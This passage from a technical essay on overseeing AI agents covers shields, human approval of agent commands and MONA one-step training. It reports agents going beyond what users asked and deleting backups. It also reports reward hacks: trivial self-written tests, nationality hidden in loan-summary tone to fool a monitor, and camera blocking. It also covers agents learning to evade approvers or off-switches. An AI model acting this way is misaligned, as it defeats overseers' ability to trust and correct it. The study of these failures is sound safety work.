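| SafePred | 41.67% | 67.31% |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% | 90.38% |

DreamGuard achieved the highest safety rate of the seven systems tested, but 13 of the 48 unsafe cases still got past it.

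### "Can stay safe" and "will probably stay safe"

A Markov chain fitted to past runs gives the probability that the agent will stay safe if it acts as it usually does in its usual environment. More data and better models would make this prediction more accurate, but it could still disagree with the winning region, which depends on whether some strategy can guarantee safety.

Suppose the server has an intact database and backup, and no conversion is planned. In 40% of runs from this state, the agent deletes both to free disk space. In another state, the agent has already deleted the backup, and a conversion is pending that succeeds 999 times in a thousand. A monitor has the exact probabilities and intervenes when the probability of staying safe is below 0.9.

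| State | Probability of staying safe | Monitor | In the winning region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies exist, no conversion planned | 0.600 | Intervenes | Yes |
| Backup deleted, conversion pending | 0.999 | Does not intervene | No |

In the first state, the agent can guarantee safety by leaving the files alone, but it often doesn't. The second is the doomed state from the earlier example.

Both verdicts are reasonable. A 40% risk is a good reason to watch the agent closely, and many people would accept a risk of one in a thousand for a single server, although such risks add up over many servers. A shield would instead let the agent keep working in the first state, blocking only the deletion of the last intact copy, and would never have let it enter the second state.

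The two tests also differ in when an intervention can help. A warning may persuade the agent to leave the files alone in the first state, but no warning to the agent can affect the conversion in the second. The monitor would not have stopped the fatal deletion, because the probability of staying safe was still 0.999 after it. Catching that step would require a threshold above 0.999, which would make the monitor interrupt the agent in many ordinary situations.

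Dhodapkar and Pishori report an 85% chance of a leak within five steps. This figure describes what agents usually did and does not show that they had no alternative, since an agent that has summarised a confidential file can still decide not to email it. In their model, every state leads to a violation with probability 1 if the agent runs unsupervised for long enough, so they predict violations only over a limited number of steps. If that probability described the agent's options, every run would be doomed from its first step.

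A prediction based on habits also becomes outdated when the habits change. If a new version of the agent stops deleting files, a chain fitted to the old version will keep raising alarms, and it will miss any new bad habit. ProbGuard does not update its chain while the agent runs. The winning region would stay the same, because it depends on the rule, the environment and the actions available to the agent, not on which actions the agent prefers.

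The test with a backup policy finds one strategy that works, which shows that the agent can stay safe. Goodall and Belardinelli's simulations estimate whether the agent will stay safe under its current policy. The probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues fall between these two because they estimate the risk that remains if the agent makes the safest choices from then on.

SafePred mixes the two. It instructs the language model to consider whether an action is irreversible or commits the agent to a path that is hard to undo, which is close to asking what the agent will still be able to do afterwards. That is the right concern in the Python case, but the model relies on general knowledge, without working out a strategy or checking that one exists. Without information about which services on that computer need the old version of Python, it may approve the change.

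## A person in the place of the shield

An *approver* is a person or system that accepts, rejects or scores an agent's proposed step. A human approver can do a shield's job even if no one has computed the winning region, as long as they can tell which steps leave it. For example, the person who runs a computer may know which of its services need the old version of Python, even if a language model that checks the agent's steps does not.

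### Four and a half hours of Atari

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between a learning agent and three Atari games. Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so they chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the barriers that protect the agent in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

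For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. A program recorded every situation, the proposed action and the researcher's decision. Saunders and colleagues then trained an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to favor blocking harmless actions over missing catastrophic ones. The Blocker then replaced the person, acting as a post-shield while the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

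Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Road Runner was harder partly because an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy stretch of the game. Training therefore rewarded deaths that the Blocker failed to prevent, and the agent eventually found situations that the Blocker misjudged. With an early version of the Blocker, the death rate climbed back almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels that the Blocker had learned to imitate, which covered 20,000 frames. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

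Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a large penalty for each catastrophe but without blocking any of their actions. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore has to stay on after training, as a shield does. In Pong, it also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

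### Catastrophes that a last-moment block can prevent

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it happens. For example, a Pong paddle approaching the bottom of the screen can still move up. They call a catastrophe *non-local* if a correction at that point would come too late. Losing a point is often non-local, because the agent may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before the ball passes its paddle.

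All the catastrophes in their experiment were locally avoidable, so the overseer only had to notice that one was imminent and supply an action that averted it, which required no skill at the game. To prevent the agent from losing points, the overseer would have had to judge much earlier whether the paddle could still reach the ball.

If every catastrophe is locally avoidable, almost every state that is not itself unsafe belongs to the winning region, so a human overseer who can recognise immediate danger will block roughly the same actions as a shield. If a catastrophe is non-local, the prefix is doomed long before it turns bad, and the overseer has to block the action that dooms it, when nothing on the screen looks wrong.

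The experiment contained no such steps, so its success does not show that people can recognise doomed prefixes. Saunders and colleagues expected their method to be more useful for locally avoidable catastrophes than for non-local ones, and noted that driving involves both. Deleting the last backup leads to a non-local catastrophe, because the harm may come hours later and blocking the agent's next action would not prevent it.

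### The cost of a person's attention

Even for locally avoidable catastrophes, the person's time can become a problem. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

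The ratio was only 166 because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the person would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to collect the same 120 examples. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days. Learning from a safer agent therefore takes more of the person's time, because the person spends nearly all of it watching harmless actions.

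Games with varied dangers also take more of a person's time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can fall off ledges in many rooms, and agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

Non-local dangers would also increase t. Someone who has to work out what could happen over the next few hundred frames will need more than 0.8 seconds. At eight seconds per observation, the original Pong task would take 44 hours.

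Later work in robotics has reduced the labour. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in the real world within 15 minutes. A person took over the controls when necessary, and the robots learned from these corrections without any reward. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) automated most of the corrections for a robot arm that performed five tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. The average rate of human intervention was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for an earlier method that relied on an operator, and the arm succeeded more often. A person could still take over in an emergency. These savings apply to mistakes that an operator can foresee by watching the robot, such as a collision with someone who has stepped into its path.

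### How carefully people check an agent's requests

A coding agent built on a language model often asks for permission before it runs a command. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, accept nearly all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these high rates do not prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

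To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) caught it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in place of permission requests. Still, an obviously dangerous command should be easier to catch than one that is dangerous only because of what is scheduled for that night.

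An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Developers' own accounts are somewhat more favourable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain higher privileges.

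That habit would help with the last backup, because the request is plainly a deletion, but only if the approver can find out whether a conversion is planned.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request. One of these actions was permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 12 of 34 people approved.

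Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. For 114 of their 140 rules, they had chosen to have the assistant ask each time, and they usually approved the unrequested actions it asked about. These figures show how often people let an agent exceed its task, but they are only a rough guide to how often people would let it cause damage, because not all of the actions were harmful.

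### Whether more information helps

Some requests are harmless on their own but complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the problem is visible only in the history.

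Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rule. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
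| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the volunteers read that the attachment contained material from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. They still had to judge whether this broke the rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance. After adjustment, it was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There was no further gain for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the stated consequence.

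The invoice leak is locally avoidable in Saunders and colleagues' terms, because refusing the final email is enough to prevent it. The leak is hard to recognise because the evidence is scattered over earlier steps, but all of it is in the log. In the backup case, the decisive event has not happened yet. From a statement assembled from the agent's past actions, the approver could learn that the file is the only backup, but not that the conversion is coming, unless the agent had already looked at the calendar. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether people make better decisions when they read a prediction of later consequences.

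In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made a mistake that caused checks to fail, and sometimes made a mistake that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the mistakes that caused failures. They often missed the others while remaining highly confident, either because their own checks were too general to expose the mistake or because they misread the evidence. A doomed prefix is similar to the mistakes they missed, because nothing has visibly failed yet.

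Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. Twelve people used it to look for errors in the agent's answers. They found errors faster than with the existing display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

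Showing people a plan in advance appears to help in a different way. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of supervision with 48 people on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan, but they were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. For non-local dangers, prevention matters more than correction, which may come too late.

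*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. For example, an operator might reasonably approve "free up disk space" without realising that the agent will delete the last backup to do it. The paper also notes that a user who is asked only after an irreversible action has been notified but has no control, so on the server, a request for approval at four o'clock would come an hour too late.

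*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative web page designs when they supervised an agent. However, several noticed that their attention had narrowed to what the agent was doing. An approver focused that narrowly is unlikely to think of an event scheduled for that night.

### What the approver of the deletion must know

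The request to delete the backup may show nothing except a command and a file name. To reach the same verdict as a shield, the approver needs to know:

- whether another intact copy of the records exists;
- whether anything could damage the database, such as tonight's conversion;
- what happens to the old records if the conversion fails;
- whether anyone can cancel or postpone the conversion in time;
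- whether the agent could make a new backup before it starts.

A shield has all of this in its model, but an approver has to remember it, look it up or receive it with the request. Designers can supply some of it automatically. For example, Anthropic's automated check now receives a summary of a project's unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

The approver may also be able to do things that the agent cannot, as the operator who scheduled the conversion can presumably cancel it. The deletion then dooms an agent acting alone, but the agent and the operator together still have a safe strategy, in which the agent deletes the backup and the operator cancels the conversion. The operator could reasonably approve the deletion only if they then cancel the conversion.

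### Asking for a way back

An approver judging the whole future would have to find a good response to everything the environment might do. To show that a step dooms the agent, the approver would also have to rule out every strategy, including those nobody has thought of.

The approver can more easily answer whether they know a way to recover from the situation the proposed step would lead to. Knowing a single procedure is enough for a yes. The approver still has to consider what could go wrong with it, but a familiar procedure such as restoring a backup has only a few steps, and the approver can try it beforehand. Bastani's test with a backup policy formalizes this question, and its guarantee also applies here as long as the recovery procedure works.

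In the server case, the approver would ask how to recover the records if the database were lost or damaged after the deletion. The usual way is to restore the backup, which the agent is about to delete. The approver can therefore reject the step without estimating how likely the conversion is to fail, or even knowing about the conversion.

This is also why the question leads to wrong rejections. On a night without a conversion, the deletion is harmless, but an approver who hasn't seen the calendar would still reject it. The approver would also reject it if they didn't know that another team kept a copy of the records. In both cases the agent can stay safe, but the approver doesn't know enough to tell.

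Approvers also make the mistake of rejecting a step because it can't be undone. They should check instead whether everyone can still keep the rule afterwards. An email sending the auditor the summary totals can't be unsent, but the user asked for it and everyone can still keep the rule once it is sent. If approvers rejected every step that can't be undone, the agent could never send a message or pay a bill.

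People may switch the check off if it rejects too many actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission requests. Designers can reduce rejections by making more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where possible. However, moving the backup to a recycle bin would not free any space on the server's nearly full disk.

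One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues already relied on backups and the version-control system Git to make an agent's mistakes recoverable. None of the approval studies described above had people name a way to recover from a mistake before they decided, so it is unknown how often they would answer correctly.

Wrongly believing that an action can be undone is more dangerous than wrongly believing that it can't. Before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer who knew about the dashboard's 48-hour delay could easily have assumed, wrongly, that it also applied to the API. An approver can guard against such mistakes by testing recovery under the same conditions, for instance by deleting a worthless project through the same interface and trying to restore it.

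## Approving a step by its predicted future instead of its outcome

A person who approves a coding agent's command normally decides before it runs. If the agent is still learning, its trainers can also let the command run and score it afterwards, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the outcome. But what the agent learns from the scores depends on whether later events can change them.

### What an agent learns from results

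An *outcome judge* evaluates a step by what happened after it. Suppose an agent deletes the last backup, and an outcome judge scores the deletion the next morning. Because the conversion rarely fails, the judge will usually find the records intact and the disk tidier, and will reward the deletion.

With enough runs, the judge would eventually see a failure, but more runs don't help if the agent can influence what the judge sees. Suppose the judge relies on a nightly check that reports whether the records are intact. The agent could first simplify the check so that it only confirms that the database file exists, and then delete the backup. Even if the conversion fails, the check will still report that the records are intact.

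This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it *multi-step* if the agent follows an undesired plan in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high reward but individually insufficient. Here, simplifying the check earns nothing by itself, and deleting the backup without simplifying the check would sometimes lead to a bad report.

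Ordinary reinforcement learning creates the same incentive even if a person scores every step immediately. The algorithm values each action by the sum of the rewards that follow, so a high score for the tenth step also reinforces the nine steps that made it possible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. Scoring those steps separately constrains them somewhat, but the agent can still gain by accepting a slightly lower score now for a much higher one later.

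Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is learning to make money through a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. Its developers notice because they scan all outgoing code. If they then penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Compressing the code is worthwhile only because of the ransom that arrives later.

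### The one-step objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes what the agent maximises. In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs to the end of the episode. A *myopic* agent maximises only r(sᵢ, a), which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Such an agent has no reason to prepare for anything. It would not write tests before writing code, for example, unless the tests themselves earned a reward.

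MONA therefore adds a second term. The agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *non-myopic approval*, a score for the step based on the approver's prediction of its long-term effects. The approver has to give this score without observing those effects.

In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as a choice between two sources of foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from the optimisation, which can discover any plan that earns reward, whether or not a person understands it. Under MONA, it comes from the approver. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only plans whose steps each look useful to the approver in advance. In the ransomware example, the agent gets no extra approval for compressing the code because the approver sees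 no benefit in it, even if the approver doesn't suspect that the compression hides anything.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph with one node for the agent's decision, others for the things that decision may affect, and *utility nodes* for the quantities the agent maximises. Arrows show which nodes directly influence others.

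The theorem uses a criterion from *Agent Incentives* (2021). Under this criterion, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) puts the idea as a question: if the agent could choose its influence on X separately from all its other effects, would that choice matter?

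For an ordinary agent choosing action aᵢ, there is a path to every later reward rⱼ:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

(In the diagram, sᵢ is the state that the action brings about, whereas in the formulas above it is the state in which the agent acts.) The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. For a MONA agent there are only two paths:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

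| Variable | Ordinary agent has an incentive to control it | MONA agent has an incentive to control it |
|---|---|---|
| The state directly after the action | Yes | Yes |
| The score for this action | Yes | Yes |
| Later states | Yes | No |
| Scores for later actions | Yes | No |

On the server, a MONA agent that simplifies the nightly check gains nothing from the better report the next morning, because that report affects only later scores.

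The agent does have an incentive to control the approval it receives now, for instance by making a harmful step sound useful. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. The agent might take the first step of a hack because that step scores well anyway, and then discover that it can complete the hack. Or it might have acquired goals that the reward doesn't express, and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later.

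Farquhar and colleagues tried to make the safety argument more precise and found that even simple claims fail, such as the claim that a longer horizon always brings more reward. In one small decision problem, an agent that optimises a single step earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also could not prove that a short horizon excludes any particular class of hacks.

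The theorem also requires the diagram to be correct. *Agent Incentives* shows that if a diagram omits a real arrow from a variable to the utility, the analysis misses an incentive the agent still has to control that variable. In MONA, an approver who waits to see later states adds an arrow from those states to the approval, and the incentive to control them returns.

### Tests, loans and a camera

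Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In each comparison, both agents received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. Two of the environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

In one of these, the model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness and validity but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, it was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

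Test scores had a tenth of the weight of code scores. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get full marks, but the code passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. An ordinary agent earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with thorough ones. A MONA agent choosing its tests counts only the test score, which is 0.1 either way, so it has no reason to make them easy.

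After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write tests that incorrect code could pass. When asked to write code that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it often returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned a lower reward in training but did much better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The result held across ten training runs of each agent.

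The hack began to develop before it was clear in the training curves. In one problem, the task was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. After 300 to 400 steps, the ordinary agent's tests for it contained only single words or nothing, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences.

In the loan environment, the agent read an invented application, summarised it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

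The ordinary agent scored higher than that, although the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The agent had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant was a teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year. When the application called her Welsh, the agent praised her low debt-to-income ratio. When an otherwise identical application called her English, the agent warned of an "extremely low margin".

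To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on applications and left everything else the same, including the supposedly correct decision. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed and was close to the best possible without using nationality.

The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid its use of nationality. They suspect that the model was unlikely to mention nationality even before this training began, so it explored hidden ways of using it.

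The third environment was a four-by-four grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent got 1 point per box, so it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. To set the approval, the researchers computed how well a policy that pushed in only one box would do from each state.

Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the one-step agent did not. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated how often neural-network agents hacked the task or did it as intended, using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

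Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked here only because the agent never tried the hack. They started training from a policy that always hacked. With MONA, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch.

They also tested horizons between one step and the whole episode, where the agent counts the rewards of the next few steps as well as the approval. A longer horizon generally helped the agent complete the task, particularly when noise made the approval less accurate, but also made hacking more likely. When the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, it started to hack only at longer horizons. In practice, a designer can't set the horizon just short of the point where hacking starts, because that would require knowing how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.

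A further environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave inconclusive results. Ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### When approval came from a trial run

In the loan experiment, the approval for each summary first came from a language model that checked it for signs of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model instead, had the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval.

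The reward hack returned under this measure, which looks like a reasonable way to tell whether a summary is useful. It returned even though the agent still optimised only one step and couldn't coordinate with its own later steps, since the frozen model made the decision. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. As before, changing the nationality changed the decisions.

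The trial run had added an arrow to the diagram from the loan decision to the approval for the summary. Shortening the agent's horizon was not enough, because the approval now depended on the later result.

If a frozen model can complete the hack, the ordinary agent in the original experiment may never have needed two coordinated steps. Farquhar and colleagues checked this by giving a frozen model the ordinary agent's summaries from different points in training. Early on, the frozen model earned almost as much from them as the agent did, so the hack required little coordination. Later, the agent earned much more because it had learned to write in a code that the frozen model could not read as well.

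The experiment covers a single two-step task, so it doesn't show how often trial runs bring hacks back. It also depended on a flawed reward, which favoured using nationality in the loan decisions. With a perfect measure of success, there would have been nothing to hack, but developers who had such a measure would have little need for MONA.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways in which an approver could arrive at a score, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

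| How the approver scores a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the step would help | They reject good steps that they couldn't build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does | They misjudge effects that they can't foresee |
| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
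| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward they get | The agent may steer them into completing a hack without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the consequences | The incentives are much like those of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the actual reward | This is ordinary training |

The safest rule is to approve a step only if the approver can see how they would finish the task themselves. It is also the most restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that approving steps by their predicted usefulness will often be best, and they did this in their main experiments.

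Delegating the prediction is risky because the approver may not see the reasons behind it. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary's tone revealed the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The approver would see only the high price and approve the summary.

The trial run with the frozen model has the same weakness as letting the approver finish the task. The agent is no longer working with itself, but it can still influence whoever takes over. Having the agent finish the task in a simulator gives some protection, because the agent can't learn to exploit real-world features that the simulator lacks.

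The order of the list is partly conjecture. Heath began to test it in the camera environment by replacing the exact approval with classifiers trained on recorded runs. His best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to hack. His training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals. He left approval based on completed simulations for later work.

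Some results are safe to show the approver. In the comments on the blog post, Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, recommends showing the approver of a computer-using agent the screen directly after each action. This would prevent many silly mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link. It is compatible with the theorem because a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state directly after its action. In the server example, the approver would see that the backup was gone, but not whether the conversion later succeeded.

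### Where the winning-region test belongs

Farquhar and colleagues' reasoning also applies to the winning-region test, though they do not discuss shields. Its implications depend on the method used to compute the region.

The shield for the server uses a model that its designer wrote before the agent acted. Its decision on the deletion depends on whether the conversion can fail in that model, and nothing that happens overnight can change it. Used this way, the test is a prediction. It resembles the safest construction on the list, in which the approver works out how they would finish the task themselves, but it checks only whether someone could keep the rule, not whether the step is useful. Bastani's test with a backup policy is even closer to that construction, because the designer supplies the procedure that would take over.

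The algorithm may find a strategy the designer never thought of, but only one built from moves in the designer's model. The server model contains the database, the backup and the conversion, but no nightly check, so no strategy in the model can rely on tampering with one.

A designer could instead run the agent forward in a faithful simulator and check whether it breaks the rule, as Goodall and Belardinelli do with a learned model. The verdict on a step then depends on what the agent does next. If the designer also uses the verdict to train the agent, the test comes close to judging the step by its outcome, in particular to the construction in which the agent finishes the task in a simulator. The agent can then improve a step's score by learning later behaviour that only appears safe in the simulator.

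Searching every possible move in a faithful simulator would avoid this dependence on the agent's habits, since it would establish whether the agent can stay safe rather than whether it will. But the search could still exploit a flawed rule for what counts as safe. Suppose the simulator counts the records as intact whenever the nightly check reports no error. If the backup is gone but the agent can still switch off the check, the search would place that state in the winning region, treating a reward hack as a safe strategy. A small model written by hand is less likely to include such a route, but it may also omit real dangers.

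### A veto and a score

A shield that blocks an action *vetoes* it, as does a person who rejects a command. A veto prevents the action but leaves the rewards for permitted actions unchanged. MONA's approval is a score that affects what the agent learns to prefer without blocking any action.

A veto therefore does not prevent most multi-step reward hacks. In the test-writing task, a shield that blocks dangerous commands would have made no difference, because writing the same test ten times is not dangerous. If later rewards still count towards earlier actions, training will push the agent towards the permitted plan with the highest reward.

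Scoring an agent's steps after it takes them can't guarantee that it avoids a fatal one. The Pong agents that Saunders and colleagues trained with penalties alone kept causing catastrophes. Scoring is therefore not enough for a step such as deleting the last backup, where even one mistake may be unacceptable.

A veto can also give the agent a reason to get around the approver. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what agents learn when a supervisor sometimes replaces the action they chose. Some common algorithms ignore the replacements, while others learn to avoid replacements that lower their reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains the difference using two versions of the SARSA algorithm. One version learns from the action the agent chose and assumes that nobody will interfere with its next action. The other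 learns from the action actually carried out, so it takes later interference into account and tries to disable an off-switch.

A milder example is the Road Runner agent, which found situations that the Blocker misjudged. An agent that works with a human approver could similarly learn which descriptions of a command the approver accepts without checking.

One-step training reduces this problem. By the theorem, a MONA agent has no incentive to disable an approver who would interfere only with later steps, because it doesn't count the rewards for those steps. It may still word its current request to win approval. The two methods can work together. Vetoes stop steps that the approver recognises as fatal, and scores remove the reward for long plans that the approver doesn't understand.

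### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

In 2020, before MONA existed, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that one-step training has a high cost and no clear safety benefit.

The drawback is that the approver has to predict what an outcome judge could observe. If an agent sends an email, a judge can withhold reward until the reply arrives and then decide how good the email was, but an approver has to decide straight away. Ngo gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its designers only had to reward it for winning. He thinks AlphaGo would have come years or decades later if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move beforehand.

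Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this, and they doubt that MONA would have found AlphaGo's move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still detect and correct. They proposed it for much more capable systems, where an approver can't tell whether a surprising plan is brilliant or harmful.

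Ngo's objection to the safety benefit is that an approver who works out the long-term consequences of each step does the same job as a reward function. He supports this with an equation. Let M(s, a) be the approver's score for action a in state s. Then define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent trained in the ordinary way on R learns to prefer the same actions as a one-step agent trained on M. If it chooses the best action at every later step, each subtracted term cancels the next approval score, and only M(s, a) is left. So for every approval function there is an ordinary reward that encourages the same behaviour, including any dangerous behaviour.

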